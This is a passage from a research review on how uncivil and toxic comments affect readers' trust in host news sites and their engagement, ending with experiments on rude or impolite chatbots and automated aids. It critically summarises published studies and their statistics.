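Lu and colleagues expected uncivil comments to do more damage under stories close to readers' own lives, because readers would pay more attention to them. The closer stories were about unemployment claims and reopening schools, and the other two were about a vice-presidential debate and a vaccine contract. They report that the results at least partly support this. However, averaged over comment order, their published coefficients give almost the same decline for both pairs of stories, and a slightly steeper one for the debate and the vaccine contract. Order had no overall effect here either.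 When uncivil comments were few, they did more harm at the top of the thread for the unemployment and school stories, and at the bottom for the other two.

### Insults aimed at the journalist

Commenters often attack the person who wrote the article. *Understanding news-related user comments and their effects* (Kubin, Merz and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, includes work by Searles and colleagues, who ran three experiments on such attacks. In the first, 465 people read a column about deadlock at the agency that oversees American elections, made to look like it came from the *Washington Post*. Some also saw a comment calling the author a known liar. These readers found the author less credible and were less inclined to look for more news from either the author or the outlet. The comment did not detectably change how credible they found the outlet.

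In the second experiment, 553 people read about nuclear talks with Iran or the cost of community college. This time the abusive comment likened the author to a whining housewife who had no clue about the facts. The outlet's credibility fell as well. The third experiment used insults specific to men or women. The results were similar, except that people were no less inclined to follow the author. Searles and colleagues had expected abuse to hurt women's credibility more than men's, but found no such difference in any of the three experiments.

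In the first two experiments, the comment accounted for between 2% and 5% of the variation in the ratings it affected. With groups of equal size, that corresponds to a g of roughly 0.3 to 0.45. Rudeness may not explain all of this effect, because the comparison group saw no comment, and a polite accusation of lying might have done just as much harm.

Wolfgang and Bhandari (2020), in *Commenter and News Source Credibility*, come closer to isolating the effect of incivility, because every comment in their experiment was critical. They showed 264 people two science stories, about climate change and marijuana, with three comments under each. The comments were civil or uncivil, and well or badly argued. People rated the news source 0.34 points higher on a five-point scale when the comments were civil (g of about 0.46), so incivility seems to lower ratings of the source more than criticism alone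 does. But the researchers chose the comments from a pool according to how civil and well argued other people had rated them, so the civil and uncivil comments may also have differed in content.

Participants rated the commenters 0.37 points more credible when they were civil. Incivility therefore lowered the news source's credibility almost as much as the commenters'. That would be a large spillover, but some of it may only be general irritation, because participants rated the commenters and the news on the same five qualities right after reading both.

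In 2023 Hutchens, Romanova and Shaughnessy, of the University of Florida, published two further experiments. The University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *The Good, the Bad, and the Evil Media* reports that people who saw civil comments in the first experiment trusted both the outlet and the news media in general more than people who saw uncivil ones. The second experiment varied the target of the uncivil comments. Comments attacking the outlet lowered trust in that outlet, and comments attacking the author lowered trust in the media generally. Participants largely ignored attacks on "the media", which is odd given the effect of attacks on a single author. Perhaps Americans have heard complaints about the media so often that one more makes no difference, but the pattern could also be chance.

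Uncivil comments did not make people in the Florida experiments less willing to use the outlet again, but abuse did in the experiments by Searles and colleagues. The target of the attacks can't fully explain the difference, because both teams tested attacks on the author. Chance may explain part of it, since reliably detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 175 people in each group. The results are also compatible if trust falls more than willingness to use the outlet, as Chen and Xia's averages for positive and negative comments would suggest.

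### Shortcuts and expectations

Lu and colleagues offer an explanation for why uncivil comments affect readers' view of the article above them. Most readers can't judge an article's quality very well. They are fairly good at noticing whether it is relevant and gives several sides, but worse at telling whether it is objective or ethically reported. They therefore rely on what psychologists call heuristic cues, which are easy to see, such as the outlet's name, the number of likes and the comments. On this account, readers take insults and capital letters in the comments as a sign of what the site is like, and rate the article lower without examining it.

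Masullo and colleagues combine this idea with a theory about violated expectations. Here, readers expect a professional outlet to keep up certain standards, and insults stand out because they break that expectation. Readers then look for someone responsible, and the outlet is an obvious candidate because it runs the page.

The two explanations predict that different outlets will lose the most trust. If readers rely on comments because they lack better information, comments should matter most on a site they have never heard of. If the harm comes from disappointment, it should be greatest where readers expected the most, usually at a well-known outlet with a good reputation. A chatbot from a large company is closer to the second case, because people expect a commercial assistant to be polite.

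Two German experiments compared known and unknown brands. Lu and colleagues discuss the earlier one, in which Prochazka, Weber and Schweiger (2018) varied whether comments were civil and whether they gave reasons. For both known and unknown brands, uncivil comments lowered the article's perceived "formal quality", meaning how understandable it was and how well the journalist had kept to ethical standards. Comments that gave no reasons lowered its perceived informational quality, but only for the unknown brand.

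Unlike many others, this experiment also had a version without comments. Neither civil nor well-reasoned comments made the article seem better than it did with no comments. The article's informational quality averaged 0.13 on the researchers' scale without comments, 0.05 with reasoned comments and −0.09 with unreasoned ones. The first two averages are too close to tell apart.

The Florida researchers also found that having a comment section made no difference to how people judged the journalism. The university infers in its summary that removing one would not affect an outlet's reputation, but that doesn't follow for every outlet. If uncivil comments do some harm and civil ones do none, a site full of insults has something to gain from removing its comments.

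In *Why User Comments Affect the Perceived Quality of Journalistic Content*, Weber, Prochazka and Schweiger (2019) then tested the shortcut explanation more directly, with 633 people. They again varied civility, reasoning and brand, and also took account of how much thought each person put into judging the article. If rudeness works as a shortcut, it should sway people who give the article little thought. The table shows where each fault in the comments lowered the article's perceived quality.

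| | Little thought | Careful thought |
|---|---|---|
| Uncivil comments | Only for the unknown brand | No harm |
| Comments without reasons | No harm | For both brands |

The top row fits the shortcut explanation, because incivility did harm only when people weren't thinking hard and had no familiar name to rely on. The bottom row needs a different explanation, since a shortcut shouldn't work better on people who are thinking carefully. Perhaps those readers recognised that rudeness had no bearing on the article but still counted poor arguments against it.

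There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers controlled the comments and the brand but not how hard people thought, and careful readers differ from careless ones in other ways. Also, splitting 633 people by civility, reasoning, brand and how hard they thought leaves only about 40 in each combination if the groups are equal, as few as in the Zurich study of the nasty effect.

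The AP results don't fit well with the idea that incivility harms only unknown brands. Among the 218 participants who had already heard of AP, ratings fell almost as steeply with each extra uncivil comment as in the whole sample. Lu and colleagues suggest that the German studies disagree because neither measured whether participants knew the "known" brand. Wolfgang and Bhandari's results also fit poorly with the shortcut explanation. Civility had a detectable effect on the news source among people who understood a lot or a moderate amount about how news is made, but not among those who understood least, who should depend on shortcuts most. The researchers treat this as a sign that news literacy strengthens the effect, although their test found no significant difference between the groups.

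Both explanations probably contain some truth, but the experiments so far can't show how much. A better test would measure what people expect of an outlet before they see any comments, and then check whether the people who expected the most were the most disappointed.

### When rudeness makes the news look better

In one experiment, incivility had the opposite effect. Thorson, Vraga and Ekdale (2010), in *Credibility in Context*, embedded a news story in a partisan blog post, and readers found the story more credible when the blogger was uncivil. The researchers explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judge things against whatever is beside them, so a sober newspaper report looks better next to a rant.

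They also found that incivility strengthened the correlation between people's ratings of the blog and of the story. This is compatible with a contrast effect, which can raise the story's average rating while some of each reader's feeling about the blog still carries over to the story. For example, if three readers give the blog 1, 2 and 3 points and the story 5, 6 and 7, the story averages four points higher, but the readers who like the blog least also like the story least.

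Thorson and colleagues' result doesn't refute the others, because the newspaper was not the host. A blogger had reposted its story on a different site, so the newspaper didn't control the surrounding text. When an outlet hosts both an article and its comments, readers are more likely to treat them as one thing. Whether incivility harms or helps opinions of nearby text may depend on whether people see the two as belonging together. An assistant's rude reply has no separate, more civil text beside it that could benefit from the contrast, although a rival company's assistant might benefit.

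*The Effects of Uncivil and Skeptical Online Comments On News Credibility* (2021), a thesis at George Mason University, reports weaker results than most published work. In its experiment with 210 people, some stories had uncivil comments, some had comments denying that the story was true, and some had none. Adding comments generally made little difference. Incivility hurt a story's credibility only when it was extreme, or "histrionic", and comments that denied the facts seemed to matter more than rude ones.

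The experiment had so few participants that it could have detected only a large effect, so it may have missed some harm from mild rudeness. The comparison between insult and denial is still useful to editors. An editor with time to answer only one comment should probably answer the polite one saying that the story is false rather than the one calling the mayor a clown. It might be better still to let another reader answer, since Naab and colleagues found that a moderator's reply repaired less of the harm than a reader's did.

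### Visible moderation

If readers judge a site by its comments, they should think better of a site that visibly deals with uncivil ones. Yeo, Su and colleagues (2019) tested this in an experiment within a nationally representative American survey. Some people saw signs that the site moderated its comments, and others saw the same comments without those signs. When the comments were uncivil, people who saw the signs were less likely to think the article biased. They rated its bias about the same as people who had read civil comments did.

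This result helps to separate the explanations. A notice about moderation would help if readers were drawing a conclusion about the site, but it shouldn't help if rude comments just put them in a bad mood, because the insults are still there. However, Yeo and colleagues measured how biased readers thought the article was, not how much they trusted the outlet. They also didn't show what happens when a site advertises its moderation for months while the insults keep appearing.

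Who moderates the comments may also matter. In *Moderating Uncivil User Comments by Humans or Machines?*, Wang (2021) told readers that either a machine or a human had moderated the uncivil comments. Those told it was a machine saw less bias in the news, and so found the story more credible. This indirect effect was larger among people who already believed that machines are accurate and reliable.

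Barr reports in *Tackling misleading incivility online* that people generally trust human moderators more than AI systems. Both findings could be right, because someone may think a human is better at telling a joke from a threat and still suspect that a newspaper's staff will delete comments that embarrass it. A machine seems to have no such motive. Barr also found that people's preferences depended on their politics and their views on censorship, so a publisher can't expect one arrangement to please everyone.

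Moderation can backfire for the same reason. Kubin and colleagues cite an experiment by Sherrick and Hoewe (2018) in which readers who knew that a site deleted some comments were less likely to agree with its article. They also cite evidence that people think better of an outlet when journalists reply to commenters directly. Readers can inspect a reply but not a deleted comment, which may be why replies arouse less suspicion.

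### The size and breadth of the evidence

Research on political incivility, a neighbouring field with more experiments, gives a sense of scale. Van't Riet and Van Stekelenburg (2022), in *The Effects of Political Incivility on Political Trust and Political Participation*, combined 35 studies of how incivility in politics affects ordinary citizens. On average, incivility lowered political trust by 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.30). The table compares this effect with those in the experiments on news, using values of g calculated from the news experiments' published statistics.

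| Experiment | Comparison | Outcome | Fall (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searles and colleagues, first | Abusive comment v. none | Credibility of the outlet | None detected |
| Searles and colleagues, second | Abusive comment v. none | Credibility of the outlet | 0.35 |
| Wolfgang and Bhandari | Uncivil v. civil criticism | Credibility of the news source | 0.46 |
| Lu and colleagues | Four uncivil comments in five v. one | Quality of the article | 0.29 |
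| Van’t Riet and Van Stekelenburg | Political incivility, 35 studies | Political trust | 0.19 |

The effect on trust in a news site may well differ from the effect on political trust. Most adults have long-standing opinions about politics but none about a news site that a researcher has just invented, so their view of the site should be easier to shift. But some of the figures for news are probably too high. With 50 people in each group, a difference has to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If journals mainly accept significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly overestimate the effect. Van't Riet and Van Stekelenburg found some sign of this bias in their own field. A real effect of 0.2 to 0.3 on trust in a host site seems a fair guess.

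They found almost no effect on political participation (−0.02, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.08). As in the Florida experiments, people said they had less trust but didn't plan to act any differently. The effect on trust was stronger for video than for other media and in the United States than in Europe. Most of the news experiments used American participants and written comments, so both differences matter here.

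Kubin and colleagues searched journal articles available by April 2022 and found 248 quantitative studies of comments on news. They report "nearly consistent evidence" that uncivil comments worsen people's view of news content and journalists, and cite only one experiment that found no effect on a story's credibility.

The evidence is weaker than the total of 248 studies suggests. More than half of the studies (131) analysed the content of comments and did not measure how readers react. The 109 experiments covered every kind of comment effect, and only 72 studies of any type examined incivility. Kubin and colleagues base their conclusion about news quality and credibility on a handful of papers, and they didn't calculate an average effect. They also excluded unpublished work and anything not in English. Those rules ruled out the George Mason thesis and the Zurich study that found no nasty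 effect for nanotechnology, so the review left out some of the less supportive evidence.

The research is narrow in other ways too. One hundred of the studies used samples from the United States, 46 from Germany and 18 from South Korea. Nine in ten studies dealt only with written articles. Of the 65 that looked at social media, 52 covered Facebook and none covered TikTok.

### Longer exposure

Most participants in these experiments read a few comments and answered questions straight away, whereas regular readers of a site see its comments for years. Their trust might decline gradually, or they might get used to the insults and stop noticing them.

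The experiment with the longest exposure was by Riedl, Chen and Whipple, who asked 747 people to act as moderators for a news site and decide which of 78 comments it should publish. This took an average of 24 minutes, or about 18 seconds a comment, according to News Co/Lab's *Moderating uncivil comments takes an emotional toll and lowers trust in news* (2019). The comments came from Yahoo, the *New York Times*, MSNBC and Breitbart, and each person saw only civil ones, only uncivil ones or a mixture.

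Participants who moderated only civil comments rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 4.52 out of 7, and those who moderated only uncivil ones rated it at 3.81. Nieman Lab's *Hey comment mods, you doin’ okay?* (2019) gives the second figure as 3.61. If the ratings varied as much as those of outlet credibility in Searles and colleagues' first experiment, the difference would be a g of about 0.55 using 3.81 or 0.7 using 3.61, both larger than the effects in the table.

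The experiment can't show whether the harm builds up with repetition, because everyone moderated the same number of comments. Testing that would require comparing people who read 78 uncivil comments with people who read five. The large gap could also have other causes. The Local Media Association's *Uncivil comments may have negative effects on news site moderators, study shows* (2019) notes that participants didn't know which outlet they were working for, so they had almost nothing but the comments to judge it by. They may also have blamed the outlet for giving them an unpleasant job. The study does suggest that deleting rude comments protects readers but does some harm to the moderators.

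Little evidence covers weeks or months. Kubin and colleagues mention an experiment by Heinbach and colleagues (2018) in which comments made an article less persuasive at first but not in the long term. If trust in an outlet behaved the same way, that would be reassuring for publishers, but daily visitors see new comments before the effect of earlier ones has worn off.

Dobber and Hameleers (2025), in *The Social Media Comment Section as an Unruly Public Arena*, surveyed 906 people in the Netherlands three times. People who read more comments on social media in the second round had deeper mistrust of the news media in the third. Because the reading came first, this is better evidence than a single survey could provide. But the researchers didn't assign people to read comments, and those who were already turning against the news may have looked for others who agreed. The researchers also measured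 how much people read, not how rude the comments were. They were mainly concerned with comments that attack the establishment, which can be civil.

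## How toxic comments change what readers do

Uncivil comments lower people's ratings of the site that hosts them, probably by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. The evidence that those people then use the site less is weaker. Participants' stated intentions to return to an outlet fell in some experiments but not in others. Field experiments, which record what people do, have found little sign that toxicity drives users away, and in one of them toxicity kept people on a site slightly longer.

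### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, had 742 people install a browser extension on their desktop computers in the summer of 2022. For two weeks the extension only recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks, for 391 randomly chosen participants, it also hid any post, comment or reply that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify, a toxicity classifier similar to Perspective. This removed about 7% of what the sites would have shown and cut the average toxicity score by 73%. The posts below moved up to fill the gaps. The researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about toxicity.

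The table shows how hiding toxic text changed the average user's day.

| | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −1.3 minutes (9%) | No significant change | −0.6 minutes (7%) |
| Adverts shown | −2.3 (27%) | −0.6 (6%), marginally significant | Not measured |
| Clicks to open a post's comments | −0.6 (24%) | −0.6 (13%) | Not measured |
| Toxicity of what users wrote | −30% | −25% | No significant change |

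People used the sites slightly more when they could see the toxic posts. Hiding these posts lowered a combined index of time, reading, clicks, adverts and other activity by 0.054 standard deviations, about a quarter of the lowest plausible effect on trust in a host. This effect is less certain than it appears in the main results. When the researchers grouped each user's days together, as is usual in an experiment that randomises people, the overall fall was significant only at the 10% level, though the fall on Facebook was still significant at 5%. The fall in users' own toxicity on Facebook and Twitter was significant at 5% with or without this grouping.

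Removing any 7% of a feed, toxic or not, might make it duller, because the sites choose posts to hold people's attention. The researchers found that the mix of topics hardly changed, so a shift in topics can't have made the feed duller. A third group that lost the same number of harmless posts would have been a better check, but this experiment didn't have one.

Most of the lost time went to other websites. Users in the treatment group spent about 2.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, adding up the estimates for each site. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly social media such as Reddit. Use fell more among people who had seen more toxicity than the median user before the hiding began. They may have looked for arguments elsewhere or found their usual feeds less interesting. In their May 2026 revision of the paper,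 Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still report less time and fewer adverts on the filtered sites and a shift to other platforms.

The change in users' own writing matters to a host because rude comments seem to produce more rude comments. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a separate experiment in which a social media platform replaced some users' personalised feeds with randomly chosen posts. Over a month, these users shared 20% fewer toxic posts, and those most interested in such posts shared 34% fewer. Some of that fall is automatic, since people can't share posts they never see. The extension experiment is better evidence that toxicity spreads, because it measured what people wrote themselves.

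### A filter with little to hide

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two much larger trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who sign up with their real names. Each trial tested a filter with 100,000 users, and neither filter significantly changed how often people visited, how much they read or wrote, or how many offensive posts they created. The first filter hid offensive comments only after a member had reported them, when many people had already read them, so views of such comments fell by just 12%. The second scored posts and comments with Perspective as soon as members wrote them and hid those at or above 0.70, which cut views of offensive posts by 95%.

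Grüning and Katsaros argue that the second trial rules out a weak filter as the explanation, but Nextdoor had very few offensive posts to filter. Before the trial, fewer than one in 1,700 posts members viewed was offensive by this standard. Going by the published averages, the filter removed about one post or comment in a thousand, while the browser extension removed about one in fifteen. If the effect on use is proportional to the share of content removed, the Nextdoor filter should have changed use by less than 0.001 standard deviations. That is too small for the trial to detect reliably, since its threshold was about 0.02. The trial is good evidence that a polite site can filter its few offensive posts without losing users, but it doesn't contradict the extension experiment.

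A site may be able to reduce toxicity without losing users. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to test alternative feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, and 9,386 people kept it for at least a week. The paper reports less polarisation and no loss of engagement. The feeds could add posts as well as remove or reorder them, so a site might be able to replace what it hides with something equally interesting.

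### Turning comments off

News sites have a simpler option, which is to close the comment section. Stroud, Murray and Kim, of the University of Texas's Center for Media Engagement, tested this with 24 newsrooms owned by Gannett, an American newspaper company. All 24 had been using Facebook's commenting tool. In late 2019 the researchers randomly assigned each newsroom to one of four arrangements for six weeks:

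- keeping the Facebook tool
- turning comments off
- switching to Coral, a commenting system that requires people to register
- switching to Coral and letting only subscribers comment

Readers spent less time on the sites without comments than on those that kept the Facebook commenting tool, according to Nieman Lab (2020). The newspapers' Facebook pages had about the same number of comments whether or not the website had comments, so readers didn't take their arguments there.

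Poynter (2021), a journalism institute, reports that only 10% of the readers surveyed on sites that had removed comments noticed the change. Even people who never commented and didn't notice the removal spent longer on a site when it had comments. Most of those who did notice said the site had become worse, according to *Gannett ends news website comments sections*, a later Poynter article. Gannett kept its comments after the trial, then ended them in 2023.

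Reading time fell partly because a page without comments has less text to read. Turning comments off also removes the civil ones, so its effects can't be attributed to incivility alone. Sites that switched to Coral provide better evidence. Toxicity scores fell by 0.05 on sites that opened it to all registered readers and by 0.04 on those that limited it to subscribers, compared with 0.004 on sites that kept Facebook. Commenting increased on the sites open to all registered readers, but lower toxicity may not be the reason, because Coral changed other things too. Commenters on those sites said they felt more disconnected from each other, possibly because many had new screen names.

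The trial's sample is also smaller than its readership suggests, because the researchers randomised newsrooms rather than readers. An even split would put only six newsrooms in each group, so one unusual newspaper could noticeably shift a group's average. The *Detroit Free Press*, for example, switched to Coral and its comments became slightly more toxic.

Average time on site can rise while the number of visits falls. This would happen if a newspaper's rude comments drove away everyone who skims the headlines and left only those who stay to argue. The number of comments is an even poorer guide to the wider audience. Poynter notes that in July 2016 almost 20,000 people wrote 491,000 comments on the website of NPR, the American public radio network. That is about 25 comments each, from 0.06% of the site's users.

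### Choosing between threads

People avoid incivility when researchers ask them to choose between comment threads. *Selective Avoidance* (Lu, Liang and Masullo, 2022) reports two conjoint experiments, in which people chose repeatedly between two threads that differed in the share of uncivil comments and their position. Market researchers use the same method to find out which product features matter most to buyers.

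In the first experiment, 235 people read four Associated Press stories. Under each were two threads of five comments, side by side, and participants said which they were more likely to "engage with". Both threads had the same number of uncivil comments, but one had them at the top and the other at the bottom. The researchers report an odds ratio of 0.30 for threads with the uncivil comments at the top, which means that people chose those threads about 35% of the time and the others about 65%. (The paper describes the threads that opened with incivility as 55% less likely to be chosen. The correct figure is about 45% less likely, since 35 is 55% of 65.)

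The second experiment had 282 participants, and its threads could differ in position, share or both. The next table converts the published odds ratios into the percentage of the time people would choose each kind of thread over a randomly selected alternative.

| Uncivil comments out of five | At the bottom | At the top |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 76% |
| Two | 59% | 53% |
| Three | 45% | 39% |
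| Four | 26% | 22% |

Moving the uncivil comments to the top lowers a thread's chance of being chosen by about five percentage points, while going from one uncivil comment to four lowers it by more than fifty. Position mattered a lot in the first experiment, probably because the threads had the same number of uncivil comments, so people had little else to base their choice on. The share of uncivil comments also mattered more than their order in Masullo and colleagues' experiments on credibility.

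Lu and colleagues also asked how uncivil each thread seemed and how much disgust, fear, anger and anxiety it caused. Perceived incivility accounted for 19% of the effect of share and 14% of the effect of position. Negative emotions accounted for no more of either effect. Readers may avoid threads they expect to be a waste of time, as well as those that upset them.

These results show which of two threads participants preferred, not whether they would leave a website. Participants had to pick one, so someone who would have ignored both looks the same in the data as someone eager to join in. "Engage with" could also mean reading, liking or replying, and participants didn't have to do any of these.

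### Disliking a site and using it more

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also ran a survey experiment, with the opposite result. They showed 4,120 people social media posts and let them click to see the comments. Clicking took time and earned no extra money. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click, an increase of 18%.

Curiosity could explain why the two experiments disagree. Lu and colleagues' participants could read both threads before choosing, so they had nothing left to find out. In the survey experiment the comments were hidden, and an uncivil post is a good sign that there is an argument in them. Readers can say they prefer a civil discussion and still open an uncivil one to see what people are arguing about.

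Readers also responded differently to hateful and profane posts. The researchers asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in future, and found some evidence that they wanted more for hateful posts than for neutral ones. Profanity made no significant difference to the amount. Readers found the hateful post less entertaining than a similar inoffensive one, and the profane post more entertaining.

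Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, explain how something can make people worse off and hold them longer. A simple equation captures the idea. Suppose the value that someone gets from spending t minutes on a site is

value = a·t − t²/2 − h

Here a is how strongly the site holds their attention, t²/2 is the growing cost of the time, and h is the annoyance that toxicity causes. The person stops when another minute is no longer worth it, which happens at t = a. The visit as a whole is then worth a²/2 − h. With some invented numbers:

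| | a | h | Minutes spent | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil site | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Toxic site | 11 | 15 | 11 | 45.5 |

The person spends 10% more time on the toxic site but gets 9% less value from it. They stay and see more adverts if the next best site is worth 40 to them, but leave if it is worth 48. A local newspaper with no competitor can therefore annoy its readers for years without this showing in its traffic. Habit has a similar effect, because people who open a site automatically don't compare it with alternatives.

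In the model, a site funded by advertising gains from the extra minute, but a site that charges a subscription loses because the most this person would pay has dropped from 50 to 45.5. The maker of an AI assistant sold by subscription therefore has less reason to tolerate toxic replies that keep people typing.

People may also stay because the toxic posts come from their friends. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 desktop users for six weeks and hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for some of them. Among those users, symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations and loneliness rose by 0.34. Hiding a similar share of randomly chosen harmless posts had no detectable effect on mental health. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from celebrities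 and institutions. The researchers' explanation is that hiding toxic posts also hides what a user's friends are arguing about.

Curiosity about other people's fights and the company of friends give people little reason to stay in a private chat with an assistant that has just insulted them. But a screenshot of the insult could bring in new users who want to see whether the assistant insults them too, even if the insult puts off the person who received it.

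### Use as evidence of trust

Neither the extension experiment nor the Nextdoor trials measured trust. The extension experiment ended with a survey on well-being and on how much people would pay, or need to be paid, to keep the extension. The survey found no significant effects, but only about half the participants could be matched to a response, so it could easily have missed an effect. The ratings in the comment experiments and the behaviour in the field experiments therefore come from different people on different sites, so they cannot show whether the readers who lost trust were the ones who stayed.

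Scrolling through a feed requires very little trust. Someone who dislikes and distrusts a newspaper's site can still read its comments, because doing so risks only their time. Heavy use can even be a sign of distrust. A reader who doubts an article may search the comments for corrections, and a user who doubts an assistant's answer may ask the same question again. Usage figures for an assistant after a toxic reply are therefore also a weak measure of trust.

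Behaviour is better evidence of trust when the person would lose something by being wrong and could easily have used an alternative. Examples might include paying for a subscription to a news site, acting on one of its stories without checking it, or running code from an assistant like Yuanbao without reading it first.

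## Experiments with rude chatbots and other impolite machines

Researchers could test whether toxic replies reduce users' trust in an assistant by giving some people a rude assistant and others an equally helpful polite one, then asking both groups how much they would rely on it. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with toxic replies from a language model. The closest one used a sarcastic, insulting chatbot but measured only emotions. Other experiments measured trust, but their machines were more mildly impolite. For example, they interrupted people or asked questions curtly.

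### Interruptions in a flight simulator

Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, tested whether an automated aid's good manners could make up for poor reliability. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, steered and managed the fuel in a flight simulator while the aid monitored the engines. When something might be wrong, the aid sent text messages about which readings to check. Its advice was correct for either eight or six out of ten faults.

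The researchers also varied the aid's manners, which they called its etiquette. The polite version gave five seconds' warning before each message, kept quiet if the person was already doing what it would suggest, and waited for them to finish one check before asking for the next. The impolite version never insulted anyone, but it interrupted without warning, repeated instructions that people were already following and hurried them on to the next check.

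People diagnosed more faults correctly when the aid was more reliable and when it was polite. They did almost as well with a polite aid that was right 60% of the time as with an impolite one that was right 80% of the time. Their trust ratings followed the same pattern.

That figure is very uncertain. The difference between those two conditions wasn't significant, but with 16 participants a fairly large difference could go undetected. The impolite aid also interrupted people in the middle of a diagnosis, which makes the diagnosis harder. People may have trusted it less for that reason, and not because it seemed rude.

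To check this, the researchers gave four more people general reminders, such as not to forget the engines, instead of specific instructions. Interruptions then made no significant difference to diagnosis or trust. Parasuraman and Miller concluded that the nagging, rather than the interruption itself, had caused the harm, but a test with four people could detect only a very large effect.

They also admit that some readers may find their main result disturbing. An aid that is wrong four times in ten doesn't deserve much trust, so any extra trust it gains from being polite could be dangerous. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground off Nantucket after a frayed antenna cable cut off its satellite positioning. The autopilot stopped correcting for wind and tide but displayed no prominent warning. They think the crew took the silence to mean that all was well,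 as it would have with a human colleague. By the same logic, users of an inaccurate assistant might be better off if a rude reply made them trust it less.

Etiquette may matter more in machines that have a personality, which an engine monitor mostly lacks. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), a later experiment with the same two levels of reliability, describes the benefits of good etiquette in previous research as especially clear for machines with human characteristics. A chatbot that writes in the first person fits that description much better than an engine monitor does.

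### A language model told to be rude

In *Does it matter who is rude?*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Ludlage (2026) had 104 people chat for about four minutes with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model. Ludlage told some that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. In each group, the model was friendly to some people and rude to others.

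Ludlage instructed the rude chatbot to be blunt, sarcastic and dismissive, but ruled out slurs, threats and hate speech. In the examples Ludlage supplied, the chatbot called sportspeople "overpaid idiots" and cooking a waste of time, and it could tell people that only the naive held their opinion. After the conversation, people rated six negative emotions, such as anger and nervousness, from 1 to 5.

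| Partner described as | Negative emotion, polite | Negative emotion, rude | Difference (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot | 1.75 | 2.65 | 1.0 |
| A human | 1.79 | 3.20 | 1.9 |

A g of 1.0 is large, so a machine's insults clearly do upset people. If you picked one person at random from each chatbot group, the one who had the rude chatbot would report more negative emotion about 77% of the time.

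It is harder to tell whether people mind rudeness less from a chatbot than from a human. Rudeness seemed to provoke more negative emotion when it came from the supposed human, but the difference wasn't significant overall (p = .12). It was significant for anger (p = .034), but Ludlage tested twelve emotions separately, and a joint test of all twelve found no significant difference. The "human" version was also told to escalate if the participant stayed calm and to dismiss them as overreacting if they got upset. The chatbot version had no such instructions, so people may have been angrier with the "human" because its replies were nastier. However, 10 of the 44 people in the human condition doubted that their partner was human, which would tend to make any real difference look smaller.

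This experiment varied tone and valence together, whereas good comment experiments vary them separately. The rude chatbot had instructions to find something to argue about quickly, and the polite one had instructions not to disagree. Some of the irritation may therefore have come from being told that one's hobby was pointless, which would annoy many people even if said politely.

More people finished the polite conversations (59) than the rude ones (45). A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five, but some people may have quit when the insults started. If the most offended left before the questionnaire, the true effect on emotion is larger than the table shows.

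Ludlage didn't measure trust, and inferring it from participants' emotions would be risky. According to a language model's summaries of participants' comments, several people found the rude chatbot funny or sassy, while others felt annoyed or judged. People might laugh at a sarcastic chatbot but not ask it about their tax return, or find it infuriating but accept that it knows a lot about tax.

### Curt, polite and condescending chatbots

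In *Exploring How Politeness Impacts the User Experience of Chatbots*, Bowman, Cooney and colleagues (2024) asked about trust. In this study, led from Trinity College Dublin, 39 young adults each tried three chatbots that ask people to record their mood. They imagined mildly pleasant situations, such as finishing work for the week, and then rated each chatbot from 1 to 7.

| Chatbot | How it began | Politeness | Trust |
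|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Rate your mood on a scale of 1-5." | 5.13 | 3.33 |
| Passive | "Sorry to bother you…" | 5.64 | 3.64 |
| Personal | "Great to see you!" | 6.05 | 4.21 |

People trusted the personal chatbot 0.88 points more than the direct one (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 1.43). Trust in the passive chatbot didn't differ significantly from trust in the direct one, even though people thought the passive one was more polite. Sounding pleased to see someone seems to increase trust more than apologising for the interruption does.

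The direct chatbot was curt but not rude, scoring 5.13 for politeness, well above the middle of the scale. The experiment therefore compares a neutral chatbot with two friendlier ones, and an insult could have quite a different effect.

Its interviews are more informative about how courtesy goes wrong. Many participants found the passive chatbot condescending, passive-aggressive or sarcastic. At the end of the log, the chatbot remarked "That wasn't too hard was it." One participant pointed out that a user might have just described a terrible day. The remark contains no rude word, so a classifier such as Perspective would be unlikely to flag it.

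The personal chatbot's friendliness raised a different suspicion, making some users wonder what it, or whoever ran it, wanted from them. When it told people that an answer would be helpful for it to know, one participant wanted to know why, and what it was doing with the data. So a company can't repair trust simply by telling its assistant to be nicer.

Bluntness can also make a chatbot's advice less persuasive. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine making a choice, such as having a burger for dinner, and then had a chatbot advise against it. One version bluntly told them not to do it. A second politely suggested an alternative, and a third let a criticism slip out, hesitated and then softened it. The blunt version made people feel more pressured and less inclined to follow the advice than the polite one did. The polite version was the most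 persuasive but also rather boring, while the slip was more surprising and funny. The study measured resistance, engagement and intentions, but not trust, and no version was openly insulting.

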